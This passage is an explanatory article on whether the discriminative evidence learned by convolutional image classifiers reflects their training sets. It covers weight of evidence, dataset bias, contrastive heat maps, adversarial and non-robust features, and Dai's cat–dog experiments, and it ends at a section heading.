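# Does the evidence an image classifier learns reflect its training set?

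## Image classifiers, training sets and the question

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "aeroplane". For about a decade after 2012 the standard design was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which is still widely used alongside newer designs. A CNN learns to tell a cat from a dog through a training procedure, without hand-written rules. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until its labels agree with those that people gave to a large collection of example pictures, the training set. Whatever the network comes to treat as a sign of "dog" (a snout, a coat, the lawn under the animal) therefore presumably depends in part on the training set. It is less clear how much it depends on the training set, and whether one could work backwards from the network to the pictures.

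### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a grid of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The first layer of a CNN holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where that patch of the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each filter produces a new grid of these sums, called a feature map, which records where in the image its pattern occurs.

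A further step sets negative values to zero, and pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping one value from each small block. The next layer's filters run over these maps instead of the raw pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those combinations. An image's representation in a given layer is the pattern of activations it produces there.

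The last layer turns the final representation into one score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Wehrwein, in *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*, interprets the scores, or logits, as unnormalised log probabilities. Adding five to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, the log odds of "dog" against "cat" equal the dog logit minus the cat logit. Evidence in this setting is therefore always comparative. *Discriminative evidence* is whatever in an image raises a classifier's score for one class relative to another, and the *contrast class* is the class from which a given class must be distinguished.

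Training starts from random weights. The procedure feeds in labelled images and computes a loss for each, commonly −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Stanford's course notes, *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as one differentiable function from pixels to class scores, so calculus shows which way to adjust each weight to lower the loss. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats the process many thousands of times.

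The slope of this loss is p − 1 for the correct class and, for every other class, the probability that the network gives to that class. Training on a dog picture therefore pushes hardest against the classes that the network currently confuses with dogs, and the push fades as p gets close to 1. This happens even if the network relied on the lawn to identify the dog, because no term in the loss refers to what makes a label correct.

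### What a training set contains

Research in this field often uses three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is the far larger collection behind the annual competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Its usual version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes and over a million training images. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of the faces of 10,177 people, and each photograph is labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" (MMLAB, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*).

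Several properties of a training set could shape the evidence a classifier learns, and the most basic is the list of classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that dog breeds make up more than 10% of ImageNet-1k. A network trained on ImageNet-1k has to separate one breed from another, but a network trained on CIFAR-10 does not, because CIFAR-10 has a single dog class. Class proportions may matter too. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size by design, but when one class has more images than the rest, a trained model tends to give that label more often, as *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) notes.

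Images within a class can also vary in ways the label doesn't suggest. ImageNet defines "tiger cat" as a domestic cat with a striped coat. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on the training images of that class. It classified 57.2% of them as "tabby", 23.8% as "tiger" and only 6.9% as "tiger cat". These figures reflect both the model's mistakes and wrong labels, but the researchers trust the 23.8% as an estimate of how many of the pictures show actual tigers. If they are right, the evidence a classifier learns for "tiger cat" has to cover tigers as well as domestic cats.

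Images can also show objects other than the one the label names. Canoes appear with paddles, and desktop computers with keyboards, monitors and desks, all of which are ImageNet classes too. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images, which are set aside for checking accuracy, show objects from more than one class. A *spurious feature* is one that goes with a label in the training set but is not part of what makes the label correct, such as water in images of boats. Finally, a training set contains some unusual images. Small wild cats, probably ocelots or close relatives, appear more than once among the tiger cats. They hardly affect any average over the class, but a network may still learn to label them as the training set does.

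### The sample and its source

The training set is a finite list of pictures. The *training distribution* is the larger source that this list is treated as a sample of. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definitions. A classifier's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new image drawn from a distribution D over labelled images, and its error on a finite test set is used to estimate that probability.

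The distinction matters when tracing evidence to its origin. A network might rely on dogs' heads because dog photographs in general show the head large and in front, or because of which 5,000 dog photographs happened to get into the training set. A second sample from the same source would preserve the first cause and probably remove the second.

CIFAR-10 comes close to the textbook case, since its makers picked the test images at random within each class. ImageNet is not close to it, because its makers gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images, and Kisel and colleagues found that the two sets differ. The training images for "canoe" show mostly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats, but the validation images show only kayaks. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires.

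Even a deliberate attempt to copy a dataset can fail to reproduce its distribution. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. The classifiers they tried lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one. Chance could account for about one point. Researchers don't seem to have simply tuned their models to the old test images, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and the better models lost less. The remaining explanation is a difference between the old and new data that was too subtle for Recht and colleagues to avoid. They add that neither distribution typically has a precise definition. "The training distribution" is therefore a useful idealisation, but nobody can write it down and compare a network with it.

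### Dataset bias, and why a matching test set cannot expose it

*Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between a collection of images and the part of the world it is meant to represent. Torralba and Efros (2011) suspected four sources in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, the classic treatment. Collectors prefer some kinds of picture (selection bias). Photographers take objects in habitual ways (capture bias). For example, in an image search for "mug", almost every handle pointed right. Labellers differ on what a category includes. And the "negative set", the pictures of things outside a class, may poorly represent the rest of the world.

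To see how much this mattered, they trained classifiers for "car" on each of six collections and tested them on all six. Average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them, was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. They also trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

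Those experiments used small collections and weak classifiers. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with modern networks and three web-scale collections whose makers had aimed for variety. The networks identified which collection an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Researchers have since run the same test on other kinds of data, including brain scans, licence plates and text, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), which still describes dataset bias as a significant challenge. All these experiments compare one collection with another. Torralba and Efros concede that comparing a collection with the visual world itself would require another dataset, which could have biases of its own. Bias in this sense also differs from social bias. Liu and He give the example of a collection of furniture photographs, which may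 be nearly free of stereotypes but still represent the world very badly.

Machine learning researchers usually test a network on images that were not in its training set. This does little to guard against dataset bias if the test images come from the same source. Suppose that every boat in a collection floats on water and that no other class has water in the picture. A classifier that responds to hulls and one that responds to water would give the same answers on every training and test image, and more test images from that source would not distinguish them. An image of a boat on a trailer or an empty lake would, but the source has neither. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) explained that they inspected the inside of a network because high accuracy on test images with a similar bias cannot prove that its representations are correct.

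Real associations are rarely perfect. If 95% of the boats are on water, the water classifier's errors on the other 5% show that it relies on water, but they lower its accuracy on boats by at most five points, which looks much like ordinary error.

### What "reflects the training set" could mean

Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, trained small networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Dog heads emerged as the evidence distinguishing dogs from cats, but whole dogs as the evidence distinguishing them from aeroplanes. Dai concluded that "the discrimination evidence the network memorized is related to training set distribution". Dai is more cautious in the body of the paper, presenting the claim as a guess that the experiment has "roughly verified" and referring to the training dataset, not its distribution. "Related to" could cover at least three claims of very different strength.

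- *Dependence*: change the training set and the evidence changes, by more than it would if one trained again on the same set from new random weights. This would be false if the network's architecture alone settled which features it used, so that any pile of dog pictures produced the same dog detector.
- *Proportionality*: the strength of the evidence follows the statistics of the set, so that water counts for more when it accompanies 90% of the boats than when it accompanies 60%, and by a corresponding amount. This could be false while dependence is true, for instance if a network ignored water below 80% and leaned on it fully above.
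- *Recoverability*: someone who has the network but not the images can infer what the set contained. This could be false while proportionality is true. If reliance on water tracked the gap between its share among boats and its share among everything else, a set with 90% and 30% would leave the same trace as a set with 70% and 10%.

These properties are not simply ordered from weakest to strongest. Recoverability requires dependence, because if two training sets lead to the same network, nobody can tell from the network which one was used. But it does not require the evidence to vary in proportion to the set's composition, as long as each composition produces different evidence.

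Dai's experiment bears only on whether the evidence a classifier learns depends on its training set. Dai swapped one contrast class for another, but did not vary the share of pictures containing any feature or try to infer a training set's contents from a network. Zhang and colleagues had already warned that the bias in a network's representations need not be proportional to the bias in its dataset, but they gave this as a reason for their method and did not measure it.

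### Two senses of "memorised"

Dai uses "memorized" for any knowledge that training has left in a network's weights, which covers everything the network has learned. In the narrower sense, *example-level memorisation*, a network gets a training image right only because that image was in the training set. (The formal measure of this is covered with the effects of a few training examples.) Learning that hulls mean boats is memorisation only in Dai's sense. Labelling a particular ocelot "tiger cat" is also example-level memorisation if the network would not have done so without that photograph in its training set.

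A control experiment by Liu and He separates memorizing images from learning general patterns. They drew several pretend datasets at random from a single collection and trained a network to say which one each image belonged to. No general pattern distinguishes random samples of the same collection, so the network could only memorize each image with its assignment. Adding images, or distorting them more heavily during training, made the task harder and eventually intractable. When the datasets were really different, the same two changes improved accuracy on new images. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers still reached 72.4% accuracy on the three real collections, although it was too small to memorize a million images individually. It had learned general patterns from its training data. Dai's dog heads also look like a general pattern, although that experiment did not test for memorization.

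## What counts as evidence for one class over another

It is hard to say whether evidence is proportional to anything without a unit for it. Statistics has a standard unit, the *weight of evidence*, which *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) credits mainly to the statistician I. J. Good. For an image x and two classes A and B, the weight of evidence for A over B is

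log [ p(x|A) / p(x|B) ]

where p(x|A) is the probability of getting that image when drawing from pictures of class A. Another name for this quantity is the log-likelihood ratio. It is positive when the image is more typical of A than of B, negative in the reverse case, and zero when the image is equally typical of both.

A single feature also has a weight. It is calculated by dividing the share of A's pictures that show the feature by the share of B's pictures that do, then taking the logarithm. In an example from *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a cough is twice as common among people with flu as among healthy people. Its weight towards flu is therefore log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms, regardless of how common flu is in the population.

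### From likelihoods to logits

The rarity of flu does affect how likely a coughing patient is to have it, and Bayes' rule brings it in. The probability of class A given the image is

P(A|x) = p(x|A) P(A) / p(x)

where P(A) is the share of all pictures that belong to A. Dividing this by the same expression for B removes p(x), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [ P(A|x) / P(B|x) ] = log [ p(x|A) / p(x|B) ] + log [ P(A) / P(B) ]

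The posterior log-odds equal the weight of evidence plus the prior log-odds, in the terminology of *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025).

A CNN never computes p(x|A). It outputs an estimate of P(A|x) directly, and the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct label, pushes that estimate towards the true value. Suppose that 70% of the pictures that look exactly like x are dogs and 30% are cats, and that the network gives "dog" the probability q for all of them. Its average loss on these pictures is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The slope of that expression is zero at q = 0.7, and every other value of q costs more. The same holds with any number of classes: the average loss is a fixed amount that depends only on the data, plus a penalty that vanishes only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Since the log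 odds of two classes in a softmax network are the difference between their logits, a network at the minimum would satisfy

z_A − z_B = log [ p(x|A) / p(x|B) ] + log [ P(A) / P(B) ]

for the images in the training distribution.

Real networks only approximate this. In a training set of ordinary size, almost every image occurs once, with one label, so the training loss is lowest when the network gives each image's label a probability of 1. A large network can get close to that by inflating the differences between its logits, which then overstate the evidence even where they favour the right class. A network that is too small can only reach the best approximation its filters allow, so it leaves some of the evidence in the images unused. Training can also stop before it reaches the minimum.

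Calibration is one partial check. A network is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives "dog" a probability of 80%, 80% are dogs. Without calibration, a given logit difference doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of evidence. But calibration alone proves little, because a network that ignored the image and always output the class proportions would be perfectly calibrated without having learned any evidence. The whole argument also covers only images from the training distribution, since the loss doesn't determine the logits for any other kind of image.

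The log-likelihood ratio measures the evidence that a collection of images offers for one class over another. The change that a feature makes to z_A − z_B measures the evidence that a particular classifier uses, defined earlier as discriminative evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* describes this as how much the input supports a class "according to the model". The claim of proportionality is that a classifier's discriminative evidence tracks the evidence in its training set.

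### Class proportions

The last term of the equation depends only on how many pictures each class has. If a training set holds nine dogs for every cat, the term adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the log odds of "dog" over "cat", whatever the image shows. An ideal network would give "dog" a probability of 90% for a picture that fits both classes equally well. A picture would need 2.20 units of evidence for "cat" to make the odds even. This is why a classifier tends to overuse the label of a larger class.

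The imbalance doesn't change the weight of evidence between dogs and cats, because each likelihood is a share within one class. To use the classifier where dogs and cats are equally common, one can subtract 2.20 from the log odds, provided the network is near the ideal and the dogs and cats there look like those in the training set. In practice, having fewer pictures of cats also gives the network less information about what cats look like.

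### A worked example

The table below uses invented percentages to show how two features that might matter, a dog-like muzzle and a four-legged body, are distributed in a collection of dog, cat and aeroplane images. The last two columns give the weight of evidence in natural logarithms.

| The image shows | Dogs | Cats | Aeroplanes | Dog over cat | Dog over aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog-like muzzle | 80% | 10% | 1% | ln 8 = 2.08 | ln 80 = 4.38 |
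| no such muzzle | 20% | 90% | 99% | −1.50 | −1.60 |
| a four-legged body | 90% | 90% | 1% | ln 1 = 0 | ln 90 = 4.50 |
| no such body | 10% | 10% | 99% | 0 | −2.29 |

A dog's body provides no evidence for "dog" over "cat", but it provides slightly more evidence than the muzzle for "dog" over "aeroplane", even though both comparisons use the same dog pictures. Missing features also count as evidence. For example, the absence of a dog-like muzzle favours "cat" by 1.50.

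Class proportions can outweigh strong evidence. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, a muzzle alone gives odds of 8 to 1 for "dog", or a probability of 89%. If cats outnumber dogs nine to one, the log odds are 2.08 − 2.20 = −0.12, and the probability falls to 47%.

*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* explains that the weight of two pieces of evidence is the weight of one plus the weight of the other *given the one already counted*. For a picture that shows both a muzzle and a body, the separate weights against aeroplanes can be added to give 4.38 + 4.50 = 8.88 only if the two features occur independently within each class. Suppose instead that every picture with a muzzle also shows a body, in all three classes. Once the muzzle has been counted, the body adds ln(1/1) = 0, and the total against aeroplanes is 4.38. A network could then reach the same answer on those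 pictures by combining the two features in different ways, so the data would not determine how much it relies on each.

The choice of alternative also matters when a class is compared with several others at once. Many definitions of the weight of evidence compare a hypothesis with its complement, here "dog" with "anything that is not a dog", although *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) notes that any alternative can be used. The complement is a mixture of the other classes in proportion to how common they are. If the other pictures are half cats and half aeroplanes, 45.5% of them show a four-legged body, and the body's weight of evidence for "dog" is 0.68. If there are nine cats for every aeroplane, the share is 81.1% and the weight is only 0.10. Class proportions therefore affect the evidence for a class against all the rest,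 but not the weight for any pair of classes.

### What evidence is not

The example helps separate evidence from three things that look like it. The first is *salience*, which is how much something stands out. The body fills most of a typical dog photograph and a viewer would notice it first, but it doesn't help tell a dog from a cat.

A feature can also be *encoded* in a network without counting as evidence in a given comparison. A network trained on all three classes needs the body to rule out aeroplanes, so its activations will probably encode whether a body is present. A researcher could then read this feature from the activations very accurately. But in an ideal network the body raises the dog and cat logits by the same amount, so erasing the feature would not change the odds of dog against cat.

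Researchers sometimes test for a *preference between conflicting cues* by building images in which two cues point to different classes and recording which class the network picks. Suppose a picture has a dog-like muzzle worth 2.08 towards "dog" and ears worth 2.50 towards "cat". The network should answer "cat", even though the muzzle narrows the margin by 2.08. The test ranks the cues but doesn't measure the value of either, which is why some researchers suppress one cue at a time. Also, the argument from the loss applies only to the training distribution, where such images are usually rare or absent.

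Spurious features, by contrast, do count as evidence under this definition, on the same terms as any others.

One way to estimate the evidence in part of a photograph is to replace that part and measure how the network's output changes. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, build on a method by Zintgraf and colleagues that does this patch by patch. It fills the patch with several plausible alternatives, averages the network's probabilities for the class over them, and subtracts the log odds of that average from the log odds for the intact picture. A positive difference is evidence for the class, and a negative one is evidence against it. This difference is the patch's weight of evidence under the network's probabilities, given the rest of the image and with "any other class" as the alternative.

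The method's weak point is how it fills in the removed patch. Zintgraf and colleagues had objected to earlier work that a plain grey patch adds new information. They instead use random pixels that fit the immediate surroundings, but this takes no account of the picture as a whole. The method is also slow. With ten samples per patch, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs about 500,000 runs of the network, which Zhou and Kainz put at 172 minutes for VGG-16, a common CNN. Their own version replaces the averaging over samples with an approximation inside the network and runs about ten times faster.

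### Why A rather than B

Most explanations of a classifier's decision are heat maps of the pixels that contributed to one class's logit. Such a map may not show evidence for that class over another, because a pixel that raises the dog logit may raise the cat logit just as much. A *contrastive explanation* explains why the classifier predicted class A rather than class B, and should leave out whatever supports both.

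Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, showed that a map made for one class may not be specific to that class. They examined layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a class's logit backwards through the layers to the pixels. On three well-known networks, the maps showed where the objects were, but those for a picture's three most probable classes were almost identical, and so was a single map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. Gu and colleagues traced this to which units the picture activates and which positions hold the maximum in each pooling layer. These are the same for every class, and they largely determine which pixels receive any of the logit.

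In pictures with both zebras and elephants, the original maps highlighted both animals for either label. The researchers therefore made a second map for an opposite concept, such as "non-zebra", and subtracted it from the first. They built the opposite either by spreading the zebra score evenly over all the other classes or by reversing the sign of the zebra's weights in the last layer. The resulting maps highlighted only the animal that the label named.

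A numerical test gave a more mixed result. Gu and colleagues covered the most relevant spot on each map with a patch of average pixels and measured how far the correct class's activation fell. On AlexNet, an early CNN, the contrastive maps produced drops of 0.209 and 0.203, compared with 0.162 for the original method and 0.077 for a random spot. On VGG-16, the contrastive maps produced drops of 0.384 and 0.391, but guided backpropagation, an older method they class as non-discriminative, produced a drop of 0.448. This may partly reflect a flaw in the test, which measures the correct class's activation but not its lead over other classes. Covering an animal's whole outline could cause a large drop even if the outline doesn't distinguish two species.

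Subtracting "everything else" also doesn't specify a rival class, and Gu and colleagues concede that their explanations for similar classes still look alike. The method in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) lets the user choose the rival. In the paper's example, a standard heat map for a picture of a spoonbill marks the bird's body, its shape and colour. When the user asks why the bird is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, the map marks the neck, because flamingos have a longer, S-shaped one.

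The method alters one step of Grad-CAM, a popular technique that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by how strongly each affects a class score. Prabhushankar and colleagues replace the class score with the loss the network would have if the correct label were "flamingo". This should work because, when the network is confident of "spoonbill", the slope of that loss is close to +1 for the spoonbill logit, −1 for the flamingo logit and zero for the rest. The method therefore measures how strongly each feature map affects the difference between the two logits, which is the log odds of one bird against the other. When the network is unsure, other classes also affect the comparison.

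In a picture of a bull mastiff, the method marked roughly the same region, the dog's face, as the evidence for that class over most of ImageNet's 999 others. Against a boxer, a similar breed, it marked the snout. On a "no right turn" sign, it marked the place where the lower part of the arrow was missing, so it can also mark absent features. These results are only example pictures, and Prabhushankar and colleagues did not test whether changing the marked region changes the odds of one class over the other. A heat map also shows only where the evidence is, so it would look the same whether the neck's colour, its shape or both mattered.

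### Evidence that people cannot see

People can name features like muzzles and necks, but the log-likelihood ratio also gives weight to features they can't name. It includes any pattern that is more common in one class than in another, even one too faint for a person to notice. The best-known evidence that networks use such patterns comes from research on *adversarial examples*, which are images that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network mislabel them.

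Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these alterations work by flipping features that do predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero, and label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is *useful* if y·f(x) has a positive average over the distribution, so that f tends to agree with the label. It is *robust* if that average stays positive even when an adversary changes each image, within a small limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. Ordinary training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, since both lower the loss.

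To test the idea, they started with a network trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10. They took each training picture, chose a different class, and changed the pixels very slightly until the network assigned the picture to that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might now be classified as a cat. They then put the altered picture in a new training set, labelled with the chosen class. To a person, every picture in this set looks unchanged and wrongly labelled. They trained a second network on the set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. If the alterations had merely exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful.

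When the target classes were picked at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. In a harder version, each class had one fixed target, so all the altered dogs, for instance, carried the same wrong label. A network that relied only on visible features would then have given ordinary dogs that wrong label, but the new network still scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

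In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to withstand adversarial changes. Ordinary training on the rebuilt set then produced a more resistant network. This directly supports the dependence reading, because only the pictures had changed, but the effect may be modest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated these experiments on CIFAR-10 and confirmed the main results, but under a fairly strong attack the network trained on rebuilt pictures was only 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly against attacks.

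#### Objections to the retraining experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small alterations might carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the altered pictures using ten features that he could prove robust. On the random-target set it reached 23.5% on real test pictures, so part of that result comes from robust features, and more elaborate ones might account for more. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.) On the fixed-target set his classifier scored 6.81%, below chance, and he accepted that non-robust features probably account for most of the result there, so the 43.7% from that set is the figure to rely on.

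In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard adversarial examples fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the retraining experiment with his examples, the new network scored only 2.5% on correctly labelled pictures. So some of what moves a classifier's logits is peculiar to that network and doesn't correspond to any evidence in the data.

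His rerun with standard alterations is also informative, because the visible features of each test picture indicate one class and the invisible features another. When the size of the alterations was limited in one way, the fresh network followed the invisible features on 23.7% of test pictures and the visible ones on 40.4%. When it was limited in another way, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Invisible features can therefore outweigh visible ones, but whether they do depends on the details of the attack.

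Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on every image in the distribution and differs only elsewhere. This criticism of the formal definition seems right. It applies less to the experiment, since such artificial features would not have carried over to ordinary test images when the visible features pointed to the wrong class.

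Another suggestion, from Eric Wallace, was that the new network was just learning what the first network knew through the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely agree in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but argue that this knowledge would be useless on real pictures unless it consisted of features that predict the class. They also say they do not claim that every adversarial example comes from useful features or that the dataset alone is responsible, though readers had taken both claims from the work. They acknowledge that some useful features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

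#### Later work on invisible features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides classification. They built CIFAR-10 training sets that held mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and used them for four kinds of training, three of which don't use labels. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned. In the worst of the four cases, robust features kept 0.79 of the performance achieved with normal pictures, and non-robust features kept 0.31. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This matters to anyone who wants networks to learn what a dog is, but the features still count as evidence in the sense of the log-likelihood ratio, which concerns only how well a feature separates the labelled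 classes.

Researchers also disagree about how invisible the features are. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that adversarial alterations contain patterns that people can identify. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are connected to recognisable ones, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset unrelated to the object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed, at rates well above chance, the label a computer would give to adversarial images. "Invisible" is therefore best read as "not noticed in ordinary viewing".

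In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the retraining experiment on five sets of small medical images. A network trained only on altered, apparently mislabelled tissue images reached 59% accuracy on real ones, where chance is 11%. They chose the target classes at random, so Goh's objection about leaking robust features applies to these figures.

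Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to ignore non-robust features, which avoids that problem. On the tissue images, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on ordinary test pictures but rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage. They saw the same pattern on most of their datasets. This fits the view that non-robust features are real evidence in the training distribution but lose their value when the pictures change. They caution that the damage was artificial and that they tried only one CNN design, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary, undamaged test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features. This can happen because a feature with a positive weight on average can still favor the wrong class in a particular picture.

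#### A few pixels that suffice

Adversarial research alters images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead looked in unaltered pixels for evidence that people can't see. They removed pixels from a picture one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. On CIFAR-10 they kept the last 5%, about 51 of the 1,024 pixels, and set the rest to zero.

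Three kinds of CNN trained on whole pictures classified these remnants almost as well as the originals. ResNet18, for example, scored 94.8% on the remnants and 95.2% on whole pictures. The networks were slightly more confident on the remnants. Four people correctly classified only 19.2% of a sample of the remnants, compared with roughly 94% for people who see the whole picture. Carter and colleagues then trained new networks only on remnants, and these scored 92% to 95% on the remnants of test pictures. On ImageNet, networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the sparse patterns are valid statistical signals in the datasets, and they call a network's confidence in them *overinterpretation*. A network trained to resist adversarial changes also showed overinterpretation, so these patterns are not just non-robust features.

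Carter and colleagues' own results give some reason for caution. A second ResNet18, trained from different random weights, correctly classified only 25.8% of the remnants chosen with the first. Which pixels suffice for a network therefore depends partly on chance, and Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the training data do little to determine which evidence a network uses. For one network, the chosen pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge because of how the procedure broke ties. A picture that is 95% blank is also far outside the training distribution, so high confidence in it need not reflect evidence that the network uses on whole pictures. Pixels that suffice for an answer may also be only a small part of what normally produces it.

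The retraining result is meant to address the worry about blank pictures, but the positions of the surviving pixels could themselves reveal the first network's answer. That network chose which pixels to keep in both the training and test pictures, and it chose them to preserve its own answer, so a new network could learn to read the answer from their positions. Carter and colleagues tried to avoid leaking the true label by always working from the first network's prediction, but that prediction is right more than nine times in ten, so revealing it would usually reveal the label too. Pixels chosen by one network design also worked for training another, which they take as a sign of real signals in the data, but a leak of this kind would have the same effect.

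Their control condition avoids the difficulty because it used a random 5% of the pixels, which no earlier network had picked. New networks trained on those pixels classified 50% to 54% of test pictures correctly, five times the rate of guessing. The information must therefore come from the images, perhaps in part from colours such as the blue behind aeroplanes and ships. The comparison with people is harder to interpret, because the new networks learned from 50,000 labelled reduced images and the four participants saw no training examples.

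## How the choice of classes changes the evidence

In an ideal network, a dog's four-legged body is strong evidence against aeroplanes but no evidence against cats. Dai looked for this pattern by training two real networks on the same class of dogs with different contrast classes.

### Two networks and their dogs

Dai trained a ResNet-18, a common and fairly small CNN, on only the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10. It reached 92.7% accuracy on validation images. Dai then trained another ResNet-18 on the aeroplane and dog images with the same settings, but did not report its accuracy.

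To see what each network had learned, Dai used *activation maximisation*, which changes an image's pixels by gradient steps so that a chosen unit or class score rises. The steps are like those of training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The method looks for

x* = argmax Φ(x)

where x can be any image and Φ(x) is the score to be raised, in this case the dog logit. Dai started from five images for each network. Four were random pictures of the other class (cats or aeroplanes), and the fifth was random noise with the same average colour and spread as CIFAR-10.

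After 100 steps at a rate of 0.0001, the cats still looked like cats to a person, but the network labelled some of them as dogs with high confidence, which makes them adversarial examples. Dai then ran 1,000 steps at several higher rates, which made the changes visible. Once the logit levelled off, the cat–dog network's pictures were covered in head-shaped patterns, while the aeroplane–dog network's pictures showed a complete dog with a head, torso and legs. Dai's explanation is that cats and dogs have similar bodies, so the head has to distinguish them, while every part of a dog looks unlike an aeroplane.

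Pictures made this way are full of fine noise, which Dai blames partly on the pooling layers. One remedy is to blur, shift and rotate the gradient slightly before applying it. Another is to subtract a penalty, or regulariser, from the objective:

x* = argmax [ Φ(x) − λR(x) ]

R(x) is large when the image looks unnatural, and λ sets how much that counts. Dai describes two choices of R. One takes each pixel's distance from the mean, raises it to a high power such as 6 and adds up the results, so it barely affects moderate values but keeps extreme ones in check. The other, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

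R(x) = Σ [ (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² ]^(β/2)

Here x(i, j) is the value in row i and column j, and the sum runs over the whole image. A penalty like this favours large smooth shapes over fur, so it can affect what the picture seems to show. Dai introduces both regularisers after the dog comparison and does not say whether the comparison used them.

Dai maximised the dog logit alone, whereas evidence is defined as the dog logit's lead over the cat logit. This difference probably matters little in a network with only two classes. The loss gradients for the two logits are equal and opposite at every training step, so plain gradient descent changes the last layer's dog and cat weights by equal and opposite amounts. The dog logit should therefore end up at roughly half the log odds, plus whatever remains of the random starting weights.

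These pictures support a claim about training sets only if an optimised picture shows what the network uses, the contrast class caused the difference between the two sets of pictures, and other classes and datasets would behave the same way.

### Whether an optimised picture shows what a network uses

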